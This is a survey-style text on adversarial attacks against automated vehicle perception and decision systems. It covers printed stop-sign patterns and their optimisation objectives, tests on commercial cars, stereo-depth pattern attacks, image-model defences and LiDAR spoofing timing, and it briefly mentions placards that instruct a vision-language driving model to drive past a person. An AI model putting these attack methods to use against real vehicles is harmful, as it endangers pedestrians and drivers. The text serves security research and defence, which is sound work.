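# Adversarial agents and environmental changes as threats to automated vehicle perception and decision systems

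## How an automated vehicle perceives and decides, and what can disturb it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software. Cameras, laser scanners, radar and a satellite receiver supply measurements of the surroundings, and a chain of programs turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. An adversary is a person or machine that deliberately tries to make the vehicle err or stop, for example by sticking a pattern on a road sign or aiming a laser at a sensor. Other road users may learn to exploit the vehicle's caution. Fog, low sun, a flooded street or a new lane layout can also mislead the software without anyone intending it.

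How much an error matters depends partly on whether a human is supervising. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, software may steer, accelerate and brake, but a human must watch the road and be ready to correct it at any moment. At level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the vehicle drives without human help inside its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A robotaxi's domain might include the streets of one city and exclude heavy snow. A level 5 vehicle would have no such limits.

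A driverless vehicle that leaves its domain or detects a fault in itself cannot hand over to a driver, so it brings itself to a safe stop, ideally at the roadside but sometimes in the lane. An adversary who can trigger this fallback can immobilise the vehicle without causing a collision.

### One scene, stage by stage

As an example, a car is travelling at 30 mph (about 13 metres per second) towards a stop sign, and a pedestrian beside the sign is about to step off the kerb. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a common label for literature reviews in security research), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) divide the driving software into perception, planning and control, and point out that each module needs correct output from the one before it. This section divides the chain a little more finely.

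The sensors output raw measurements. A camera produces an image. LiDAR emits infrared laser pulses, times their reflections and produces a cloud of 3D points, some of them on the pedestrian's body. Radar measures the range and bearing of objects and how fast they approach or recede. Cameras perform poorly in low light, LiDAR can register a laser pulse from another source as its own echo, and radar works in fog and rain but has coarse angular resolution.

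Perception software turns these data into a list of objects. A neural network draws boxes on the camera image, each with a label ("stop sign", "person") and a confidence score, while a LiDAR detector produces 3D boxes. Sensor fusion combines the camera and LiDAR information, either early, by merging low-level data before detection, or late, by projecting each LiDAR box onto the image and pairing it with a camera box when the two overlap enough. A tracker then links the results from frame to frame, which gives the pedestrian a persistent identity and a velocity. It opens a track after several consecutive detections and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, requires four consecutive detections and six consecutive misses, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023).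 Localization software combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and often a detailed map to estimate the car's own position, sometimes to within centimetres.

The prediction stage uses the pedestrian's track to forecast one or more likely paths for the next few seconds, such as crossing or waiting. The planning stage combines that forecast with the stop sign and the map to produce a path with a speed at each point. In this case, the path ends at the stop line. The control stage converts the path into brake and steering commands, often with a PID controller, a feedback rule that responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The car slows, which changes the next image, and the cycle repeats. Some designs replace several or all of these stages with a single "end-to-end" model that maps sensor data to a path or directly to commands.

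### Three kinds of disturbance

Write *x* for a scene and *L(f, x)* for the loss that the driving software *f* incurs in it. In the simplest case the loss is 1 if the vehicle hits something, breaks a traffic rule or stops without cause, and 0 otherwise, so that an average loss is a failure rate. When scenes come from the distribution *P* on which engineers built and tested the system, the average loss is

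$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\,L(f, x)\,]$$

where the symbol E stands for an average. Weather, a new city or altered road markings replace *P* with some other distribution *Q*. Engineers call this distribution shift, and the quantity of interest becomes

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[\,L(f, x)\,]$$

An adversary does not sample at all. He picks the most damaging alteration δ from an allowed set Δ, for instance all stickers that fit on a stop sign, and the loss is

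$$R_\Delta(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f, x + \delta)\Big]$$

where *x* + δ means the scene with the alteration in it. If Δ includes the option of doing nothing, this worst-case loss is never smaller than the average loss on expected conditions. There is no fixed order between the worst-case loss and the loss under shift. A vehicle that resists every sticker in Δ may still fail in fog, because Δ contains no fog.

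An invented example shows how much the same software's failure rate can differ between chance, environmental change and deliberate attack. Suppose the software misses a stop sign under one combination of stains, shadow and viewing angle, which occurs by chance in one scene in a million. A fleet that passes 10,000 stop signs a day would encounter it about once in 100 days. A test on a million random scenes has a 37 per cent chance of not including it, and testers need about three million scenes for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. If low winter sun produces this combination in one scene in a thousand, the failure rate in winter is a thousand times higher. Suppose an attacker then reproduces the combination with a sticker on one sign that 500 of the fleet's vehicles pass each day. If the sticker works at every pass, that sign causes 500 failures a day, compared with about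 one in 2,000 days by chance.

Real stickers seldom work at every pass, and much of the research concerns how close an adversary can come to it.

### What an adversary knows, can do and wants

Security researchers justify the set Δ with a threat model, which states what the adversary knows, can do and wants. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. Its adversary knows the internals of the camera model (a white-box attack; in a black-box attack the adversary would not) but nothing about the car's other software. The adversary can print a pattern and fix it to a road, sign or building, but cannot touch it afterwards or alter the LiDAR or satellite data. The goal is to make the car stop or leave its lane.

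In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted 21 papers by what they assume about the attacker. In twelve papers the attacker works from outside the vehicle, ten times by changing the surroundings and twice by interfering with a sensor. In six, the attacker alters the model's input while the vehicle drives, for example through malware, and in three the attacker corrupts the model or its training data beforehand (one paper appears in both groups). Only four papers describe attacks that work without access to the model's internals. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that needing this access seriously limits how realistic the other attacks are. An outsider using a sticker, for example, needs a leaked model or a close substitute to work out what to print on it.

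The grid below sorts attacks by the channel through which they reach the vehicle and by their effect on it. Each cell contains one example, or a dash where there is no obvious one.

| Channel | Missed object | Phantom object | Wrong position | Wrong intention | Needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the scene | Pattern on a stop sign or a T-shirt | Image of a person projected onto the road | Road patch that shifts the detected lane | Objects around a parked car that make it seem about to move | Roadside objects that the planner treats as a reason to wait |
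| Signals to sensors | Laser pulses that mask real LiDAR echoes | False LiDAR or radar echoes | False satellite signals | Moving phantom on a collision course | Phantom close ahead |
| Behaviour of road users | – | – | Movement that makes the tracker swap two identities | Car driven along a path chosen to mislead prediction | Pedestrian who steps out to make the car yield |
| Messages between vehicles | Shared data with an object deleted | Shared data with an object added | False report of a vehicle's location | False report of braking | False hazard warning |
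| Written text | Placard that tells the model to drive on past a person | – | – | – | Placard that orders a stop |

The columns also apply to unintentional disturbances, such as fog that hides objects or glare that can hide a traffic light. The text row fits the columns least well, because a vision-language model (one that takes images and text together) may detect the pedestrian correctly and still follow the text on the placard.

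### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

An attack succeeds at component level when it makes one part, such as the sign detector, give a wrong output, and at system level when it changes what the whole vehicle does. Much of the early research measured only component-level success. In 2022 Shen, Wang and colleagues listed six gaps in the field in another *SoK*. They considered the lack of evaluation on whole driving systems the most critical methodological gap, and built an open test platform to close it. A year later Wang and colleagues measured what component-level evaluation had missed.

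Researchers printed full-size stop signs with published adversarial patterns, which are computed to mislead a neural network, and filmed them along a car's line of approach from 45 metres down to 4. They used the video to calculate how often each of four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, and ran it ten times at each tested speed between 25 and 35 mph. The most effective pattern hid the sign 71.2 per cent of the time, but the car did not cross the stop line in any run.

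Part of the explanation is how the average was calculated. The 71.2 per cent is the simple mean of the nine distance bands for an older detector, YOLO v2. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, the pattern scored almost 100 per cent, but the detector did not find an unaltered sign there either. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

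The tracker accounts for more. At 30 mph the simulated car needs about 15 metres to brake, so a detection just before that point is enough. Between 15 and 20 metres a newer detector, YOLO v3, still found one of the altered signs in 90.4 per cent of frames. With Apollo's setting the track disappears only after six misses in a row, and if misses are independent, as they were in the simulation, the chance of that in any given six frames is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million. Raise the miss rate to 94 per cent and the chance becomes 0.94⁶, about 69 per cent. (Some commercial vehicles add a memory for signs, which makes the adversary's task harder again.)

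Wang and colleagues reached that 94 per cent with a pattern they had redesigned themselves to account for the vehicle. They optimised it only for distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector finds the sign. They also weighted each apparent size of the sign by how often an approaching camera records it. Apparent size *s* is inversely proportional to distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size falls as 1/*s*². The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70 per cent, though it was only 10 per cent for one detector at 25 mph.

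The zero result also depended on the tracking and braking settings. Under other settings, one of the original patterns caused violations in 18 per cent of runs on average. An adversarial T-shirt from earlier work, used without redesign, caused the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs, and this rate rose steeply with speed. The car is therefore protected when the component score is low near the braking point, but a high score elsewhere gives little indication of whether the car is safe.

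Later stages can also override a model's mistaken output. Wong and colleagues tested printed patches in CARLA, a driving simulator, on three agents from a public research competition. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three. Patches meant to steer it, tried on two agents, bent the path the model proposed but did not move the car out of its lane. One agent has a rule that discards the model's steering when it points too far from the next satellite waypoint, and the attack worked when the researchers switched that rule off. The other agent kept to its lane even without its rules, probably because of its PID controller. These were camera-only research agents, and no deployed vehicle uses them as far as the researchers know. The difference between the stopping and steering results may be partly explained by the satellite rules, which compare the car's heading with an independent source.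 None of the agents had a comparable check on commands to brake.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a further *SoK*, generalise from such cases. For each attack they draw a graph that runs from the physical act, through errors in successive modules, to a consequence on the road. They attach conditions to every step, such as how precisely the adversary controls the error, how many frames it lasts and how close to the vehicle it appears. For example, an adversary can use a laser to fake a car ahead. The phantom has to appear very near to force hard braking directly, but phantoms within about five metres are difficult to create against modern LiDAR and robust detectors. A phantom farther out can force hard braking indirectly. If the phantom moves steadily over many frames, the vehicle starts tracking it, the prediction module extends its motion into the vehicle's lane, and the planner brakes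 to avoid the predicted conflict.

Downstream modules can amplify an error as well as absorb it. In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, and the tracker dropped the car's track, which also removed the forecast of its path. In another, a one-second delay in the LiDAR data made a fusion model miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Both demonstrations used recorded data, so the software's actions could not affect the next frame. *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against end-to-end driving, calls such open-loop evaluation insufficient and uses closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what it senses next.

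The graphs are limited because Zhang and colleagues built them by hand and in qualitative terms, so they show which routes to harm are open but not how probable each one is. Of the 15 specialists who reviewed samples, at least 90 per cent rated them correct or largely correct on each count, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. Details of a particular vehicle can also close a route. For example, earlier attacks exploited a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane marks.

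It is still unknown how many published attacks change a vehicle's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues examined 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, drones and ground robots, but do not calculate a success rate from them. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues narrowed 9,748 search results to 50 papers and kept 21. Their selection criteria excluded papers that reported no system-level failure and attacks that involved no deep-learning model, so 21 out of 50 cannot be used to estimate how often attacks succeed.

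There is least evidence about vehicles that combine several sensors, as most robotaxis do. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, researchers had tested only 4 under sensor fusion. The 21 papers in the taxonomy are split fairly evenly between single-sensor and multi-sensor systems. The multi-sensor attacks show that fusion can fail, but almost all of them required white-box knowledge of the model.

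## Altered road signs and printed patterns

A printed pattern cannot change once it is on a sign. The camera of an approaching car records the sign first as a small blotch, then larger and from a shifting angle, in whatever light the day provides, and the pattern has to mislead the image model in most of those views. By 2018 researchers could do this against a single neural network. Most of the patterns that a later team tried on cars from the showroom had no effect. (Signs that carry readable commands for driving models exploit a different weakness, which has its own section.)

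### One pattern for many views

An image model is a differentiable calculation, so anyone with a copy can work out how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's error. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

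Here *J* is the model's training loss, *θ* its parameters and *y* the correct label. Stronger methods such as Auto-PGD repeat the step many times and keep the total change within a limit. Such an alteration is tailored to one image and may lose its effect when the camera moves.

To get a pattern that survives movement, researchers average over many views. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the objective of the best-known method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), in this form:

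$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X_V}\Big[\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

The last term averages the model's loss over images *x_i* of the sign at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting. *T_i* rotates and scales the pattern δ to fit each image. The loss is small when the model outputs *y\**, the wrong label that the adversary wants, so minimising it produces a pattern that tends to cause that error across these conditions. The mask *M* confines the pattern to the surface of the sign. The first term, with weight *λ*, keeps the alteration small, and NPS (the "non-printability score") penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. An adversary who wants to hide the sign from a detector replaces the last term with one that falls as the detector's confidence falls.

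Having to print one pattern for all views restrains the adversary. The worst-case loss in the previous section allowed a fresh alteration for every scene. With *L* as the loss of the driving software, as before,

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f, x + T(\delta))\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta} L(f, x + T(\delta))\Big]$$

so the average damage from a sticker can never exceed the damage from an attacker who could redraw it for each frame. Experiments that recompute the alteration frame by frame give an upper estimate of what a printed pattern could do.

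### The sticker experiment of 2018

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues introduced the RP2 attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They used it to design a few black and white stickers that, when placed on a real stop sign, were meant to make a network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The network did so in 100 per cent of images taken in a laboratory setting and 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. Technology magazines had reported the work in 2017, based on a preprint, under headlines about confusing self-driving cars.

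The experiment involved no self-driving car, tracker, planner or brakes. It tested a classifier, which labels a sign that a detector has already located, and the researchers knew the classifier's internals. The same group published a version of RP2 for detectors later in 2018. The experiment showed convincingly that the attack works against this one component, but the average over frames does not show where on the approach the attack failed in the remaining 15 per cent. In a car that retains a sign once it has detected it, those frames can determine whether the attack succeeds.

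### Four cars from the showroom

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four cars from model year 2023 or 2024. The attacks targeted traffic sign recognition, a driver-assistance feature that detects signs with a windscreen camera and displays them to the driver. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify which cars they tested. They name five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) and call the four tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

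Manufacturers keep their models secret, so Wang and colleagues computed the patterns on two public substitutes, the detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They used the detector version of RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE, the only three hiding methods that earlier papers had shown to transfer between models in the physical world. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with the teams' advice and tested them on the models used in the original papers. The success rates for RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published figures, and the rate for SIB was higher than published.

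The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. (The section on disturbances that occur together covers altered signs in glare or fog.) An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, that is, before the car passed a stop sign or just as it passed a 25 mph speed limit sign. The tests covered all 30 combinations of three attacks, two substitute detectors and five pairings of car and sign, with three runs each.

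Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between academic models in the original papers. The results in those papers were also poor predictors of which method would work. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, and had been demonstrated on an unnamed commercial vehicle, but it failed against all four cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9 per cent, but produced one of the two successes.

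Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so a single result of zero is weak evidence. A pattern that works 63 per cent of the time would still fail three times in a row about once in twenty. The 84 failures in 84 runs across the 28 combinations are stronger evidence. The team notes that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours per car, during which the light would change. They also estimate that their results cover at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, while the team tested one model from each of four brands.

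Success was measured by what the car displayed. If C2 misses a stop sign, no icon appears, but the driver can still see the sign. A driverless vehicle that relied on the same software would have no driver as a backup, though its map might include the stop sign. Maps probably didn't help the commercial cars in this test, since no map contains a temporary sign on a parking roof.

### A detected sign stays in memory

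While looking for the cause of the low success rate, Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it was gone. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C1 never retained the sign, but C2, C3 and C4 kept it in memory every time, even after a minute, and cleared it only when they passed its position. The researchers call this behaviour spatial memorization. An ordinary tracker, like the one in the group's 2023 simulation, typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

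The consequence for an adversary depends on whether he wants to hide a sign or to fake one. Suppose that a car has *n* separate moments on its approach at which it could detect and store a sign, and that success at one moment is independent of success at the others. If a pattern hides the sign with probability *h* at each moment, it has to succeed at every one of them:

$$P_{\text{hide}} = h^n$$

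If a pattern makes the car see a false sign with probability *a* at each moment, one success is enough:

$$P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-a)^n$$

Suppose a vehicle has ten independent chances to detect a sign during an approach and remembers any sign it detects once. A pattern that hides a real sign 90 per cent of the time at each chance has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of keeping it out of memory. A false sign that is detected only 10 per cent of the time at each chance gets into memory with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. To succeed on nine approaches out of ten, an adversary would need a success rate at each chance of about 99 per cent to hide a real sign, but only about 21 per cent to get a false one into memory.

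Successive frames, however, are far from independent. The same network processes the same pattern in the same light, so a pattern that fooled it a moment ago will probably fool it again. If all ten moments succeed or fail together, hiding works with probability 0.9 and faking with probability 0.1, as for a single moment. If the ten moments behave like two independent ones, the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.19. Correlation therefore makes hiding easier and faking harder than the simple formula predicts.

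Uneven success along the approach instead lowers the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout. A pattern that always hides the sign at nine moments and never at the tenth also averages 90 per cent, but it always fails against a car that remembers a single detection. If the moments are independent, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is highest, for a given average, when the pattern is equally likely to work at every moment.

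Wang and colleagues built two metrics on the same reasoning, which let others estimate system-level success from ordinary measurements on academic models. Divide the distance *D* from which a detector normally finds the sign into *k* equal bands, and let *h_i* and *a_i* be the average per-frame success rates in band *i*. At speed *v*, if the system needs *t* seconds to store a sign, the approach contains *n* = *D*/(*vt*) moments, and each band stands for *n*/*k* of them:

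$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} h_i^{\,n/k} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - a_i)^{\,n/k}$$

SysHA estimates the success rate of hiding attacks, and SysAA estimates that of "appearing" attacks, which fake a sign. With equal rates in every band, SysAA is never smaller than SysHA and can be much larger. At a rate of one half and five moments, hiding succeeds 3 per cent of the time and faking 97 per cent.

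The researchers printed the patterns, measured them outdoors in five-metre bands out to 30 metres, and averaged the results over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second. The white-box columns below give results for the model on which each method originally worked, and the transfer columns give averages over six other models.

| Method | White-box: average of frames | White-box: SysHA | Transfer: average of frames | Transfer: SysHA | Combinations that worked on the cars |
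|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

The distance range where an attack works least well explains much of the drop. FTE hid the sign in 88.9 per cent of frames within five metres but in only 3.1 per cent between 15 and 20 metres, where any car with this memory would detect and store the sign. SIB hid the sign in at least 56 per cent of frames in every distance range.

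Averaging over frames understates the effect of false signs relative to hidden ones. By that measure, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as effective as its appearing attack in the white-box setting. By the new metrics, the appearing attack is more effective, at 87.6 per cent compared with 45.1 for the hiding attack in the white-box setting, and 64.2 compared with 12.4 on transfer. One refinement of the appearing attack nests a small pattern for short range inside a larger one for long range. It raised the frame average by 22 per cent but SysAA only from 98.2 to 100, because the plain version already produced a detection somewhere on nearly every approach.

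These percentages depend heavily on the correlation between moments, which both formulas ignore, and on *t*, the time needed to store a sign. Nobody has measured either in the cars. The parking-roof experiment showed that one second is long enough, but the true value could be much shorter. With a hiding rate of 0.9 everywhere, a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 30 mph, SysHA is 79 per cent if *t* is one second and about 1 per cent if *t* is a twentieth of a second. It is therefore safer to use the metrics to compare attacks than to predict results for a particular car.

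Spatial memorization also does not explain which cars resisted the attacks. C1 withstood every attack without it, and both successful attacks were against C2, which has it. Wang and colleagues call it one potential major factor, and a sample of four cars can hardly support a stronger claim. C1's detector may differ too much from the public detectors for the patterns to transfer.

The slow speed of the rooftop tests may also make memory look more protective than it would be on a road. If a car can detect a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to store it, an approach at 5 mph gives it about 18 chances to do so, and one at 30 mph gives it three. A pattern with a 0.9 probability of blocking each chance would hide the sign on 15 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and 73 per cent at 30 mph, again assuming independence. By the same logic, the two patterns that did beat C2 at 5 mph must have suppressed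 detection almost continuously.

The commercial tests covered only attacks that hide signs, so the prediction that false signs are the easier attack rests on the formulas and on academic models. That prediction would be weaker for a car whose memory discarded any sign not confirmed by several detections or a map, though such a car would miss some real signs. An attack like the 2018 stickers, which turns one sign into another, also depends on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work at long range. If later readings overwrite earlier ones, the car has to misread an altered speed limit sign at the closest point.

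### Stripes and stereo depth

Patterns can also corrupt distance. A stereo camera is a pair of cameras mounted side by side, and a nearby object appears at noticeably different horizontal positions in the two images. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the relation between that difference, the disparity *d*, and the depth *z*:

$$z = \frac{bF}{d}$$

where *b* is the distance between the cameras and *F* the focal length in pixels. The software finds *d* by sliding a small piece of the left image along the right one until the mismatch, or matching cost *C*, is lowest. On a surface that repeats every *s* pixels, the piece fits equally well in many places. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the ambiguity as

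$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ms)$$

for any whole number *m*.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the error. Two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.3 metres apart, and a railing with bars every ten centimetres stands ten metres away. The true disparity is 30 pixels, and the bars repeat every ten pixels. In that part of the image, matches at 40 and 20 pixels look just as good as the correct one, but they correspond to depths of 7.5 and 15 metres.

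*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) reports a study of perception systems' vulnerability to repeating patterns, led by Sara Rampazzi with two universities in Japan. Her team found this vulnerability in several sensors, in traditional matching algorithms and in neural networks. In one demonstration, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The automated vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi points out that no attacker is necessary, because striped fences and other regularly spaced objects occur naturally. The same ambiguity can therefore result from ordinary distribution shift as well as from a deliberate attack.

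The announcement does not report the error in metres or a success rate, and it describes no test that used LiDAR or radar to check the cameras. The team will present the full study in November at ACM CCS, a security conference. The announcement's description of the vulnerability as "previously overlooked" is too strong, because *DepthVanish* had described the ambiguity in 2025 and cited earlier attacks that filled the whole image with repetitive noise.

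It is also unresolved how well small patterns work. According to the announcement, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* reports that plain repetition inside a small patch barely changed the distance estimate (7.1 metres for a true distance of 7), and that an effective patch needed a more elaborate structure. The two groups may have tested different software, and the matching network probably uses the surroundings of a small patch to resolve the ambiguity. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) instead cover the whole object with a camouflage texture, which misled stereo networks from several viewpoints.

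Measurement is difficult in this line of work. In the physical test in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a small unmanned vehicle with cameras mounted as high as an SUV's drove towards a pair of printed patches, from ten metres away to two metres, and recorded about 144 image pairs. The vehicle had no LiDAR, so the reference depth came from another stereo estimate.

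Rampazzi's team set out to fix the cause of the depth errors. It changed the traditional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid selecting a wrong depth, and it modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. The team tested both changes in simulation and on a real vehicle but, again, has not yet published figures. This approach has an advantage over training on more striped images because the ambiguity comes from the geometry and recurs with every new pattern that has the same spacing.

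### Four defences for image models

No comparable repair exists for general image models, so researchers try to make the models themselves harder to mislead. Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of defence on two tasks. The driving model of OpenPilot, the driver-assistance system, estimated the distance to the car ahead in recorded video, and YOLOv8 detected stop signs. The distance attacks digitally altered the car ahead in each frame, so they were stronger than anything a printer could produce. Because the video was recorded, the tests did not measure whether a vehicle would brake.

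The undefended driving model was most vulnerable at close range. When the car ahead was within 20 metres, Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.45 metres, while random noise caused an error of 0.3 metres. The table gives average errors under Auto-PGD. A positive error means the model overestimated the distance to the car ahead.

| Defence | Error at 0–20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per image |
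|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | – |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | about 20 ms |
| Reduced colour precision | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | none |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1–2 s |

The three kinds of image processing (blurring, reduced precision and randomization) clean or scramble the image before the model receives it. Randomization helps greatly at close range, but a distant car covers so few pixels that the scrambling destroys its image, and the model then estimates that the car is more than 20 metres closer than it is. A vehicle with this defence might brake for traffic that is still far away.

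Adversarial training puts altered images into the training set. Its ideal form minimises the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Chen and colleagues retrained a sign detector and a driving model on prepared sets of attacked images, using 416 stop signs and 9,600 video frames. The models learned to handle the attacks in their training images but could become more vulnerable to others. After training on RP2 examples, the sign detector's mean average precision, which reflects both missed signs and false detections, fell to 40.8 per cent against FGSM, from 72.7 per cent without any defence. Training on a mixture of four attacks gave more even results, but the driving model trained this way underestimated distances of 60 to 80 metres by an average of 43 metres when the image contained only random noise.

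Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to different views of the same object. The researchers tested it only on stop signs and described the gains as modest. Against FGSM, the score rose by three to seven points, but the trained detector found 52 to 59 per cent of the signs, compared with 61 per cent for the undefended detector.

A diffusion model, which generates realistic images by removing noise step by step, can redraw an attacked image without the pattern. This was the most effective defence for stop signs, scoring at least 93.7 per cent under every attack. It is currently too slow to use, because a car at 30 mph travels between 13 and 27 metres in the one to two seconds the model takes to process an image, which can exceed the car's braking distance.

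The stop-sign results deserve some caution because the attacks were weak. The undefended detector still scored 95 per cent under Auto-PGD and 89 per cent under RP2. Random noise, which is not a real attack, lowered its score more than either attack did.

When a system has spatial memory, a defence against hiding has to work only once during the approach, while a defence against a false sign has to work at every moment, as Wang and colleagues also note. In the ten-moment example, cutting the hiding rate from 0.9 to 0.7 per moment reduces the adversary's overall chance of success from 35 per cent to 3 per cent. Halving the false-sign rate from 0.1 to 0.05 still leaves the adversary a 40 per cent chance.

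All these gains assume an adversary who does not react. Chen and colleagues report no adaptive attack on any of the four defences, that is, no attack by someone who knows the defence and optimises against it. For image processing the adaptation is conceptually simple. If the car applies a random transformation *g* before its model, the adversary averages over *g* as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i,\, g}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(g(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta))),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

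RP2 already averages over changes of scale and angle, and random resizing is another change of scale. A diffusion model greatly increases the computation an attack needs, which may deter some attackers but doesn't guarantee protection. Of the four defenses, only adversarial training, in its ideal form, anticipates an attacker who adapts, because its inner maximization finds the worst alteration for the current model. Training on a prepared set of attacked images loses this advantage, because an attacker can compute new patterns on the retrained model.

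## False signals sent to LiDAR and satellite positioning

LiDAR and satellite receivers both calculate distance from the travel time of a signal. An adversary who transmits a convincing fake signal at the right moment makes them calculate a false distance. Security researchers call this spoofing. It is more direct than misleading a camera with a sticker, which changes the scene in front of the camera.

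### Distance from travel time

If the echo of a LiDAR pulse arrives after a time *t*, the distance to the object is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. The division by two accounts for the journey out and back. The echo from an object 20 metres away takes about 133 nanoseconds. Suppose the sensor accepts a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds later than the real echo. The error is

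$$\Delta d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2} = \frac{(3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{m/s})(100 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{s})}{2} = 15\ \text{m}$$

and the object appears to be 35 metres away. A false pulse 100 nanoseconds early would put it at 5 metres. The sensor assigns each echo to the direction in which it is scanning at that moment, so an adversary who can predict the scan can also choose the direction of a false point, within the sector his laser reaches. The timing has to be very exact. An error of 0.7 nanoseconds moves a point by ten centimetres.

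An injection attack adds points where there is no object. If the detector classifies them as a car, the vehicle may brake hard, swerve or stay stopped. A removal attack shifts the echoes of a real object, either to random positions or to distances so short that the sensor discards them. The vehicle may then fail to brake when it should.

As with road signs, an attack that hides a real object has to last longer than one that creates a fake object. A fake object can make the car brake hard within a few frames, but a pedestrian must stay hidden until the car is too close to stop.

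### Sixty points that passed for a car

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Baidu Apollo detect a false vehicle about five metres ahead of the car. They first reproduced false point patterns from earlier work, but none produced an obstacle. Their laser covered only 8 degrees of the sensor's view, too narrow an area to reproduce the shape of a nearby car. They then used white-box knowledge of Apollo's detector to calculate where to place the few available points so that it would report a vehicle. Optimisation alone succeeded 30 per cent of the time on average, and adding a broader search for starting positions raised this to about 75 per cent. In Apollo's simulator, with recorded driving data, the false vehicle made a moving car brake suddenly and kept another from moving off after it had stopped at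 a red light.

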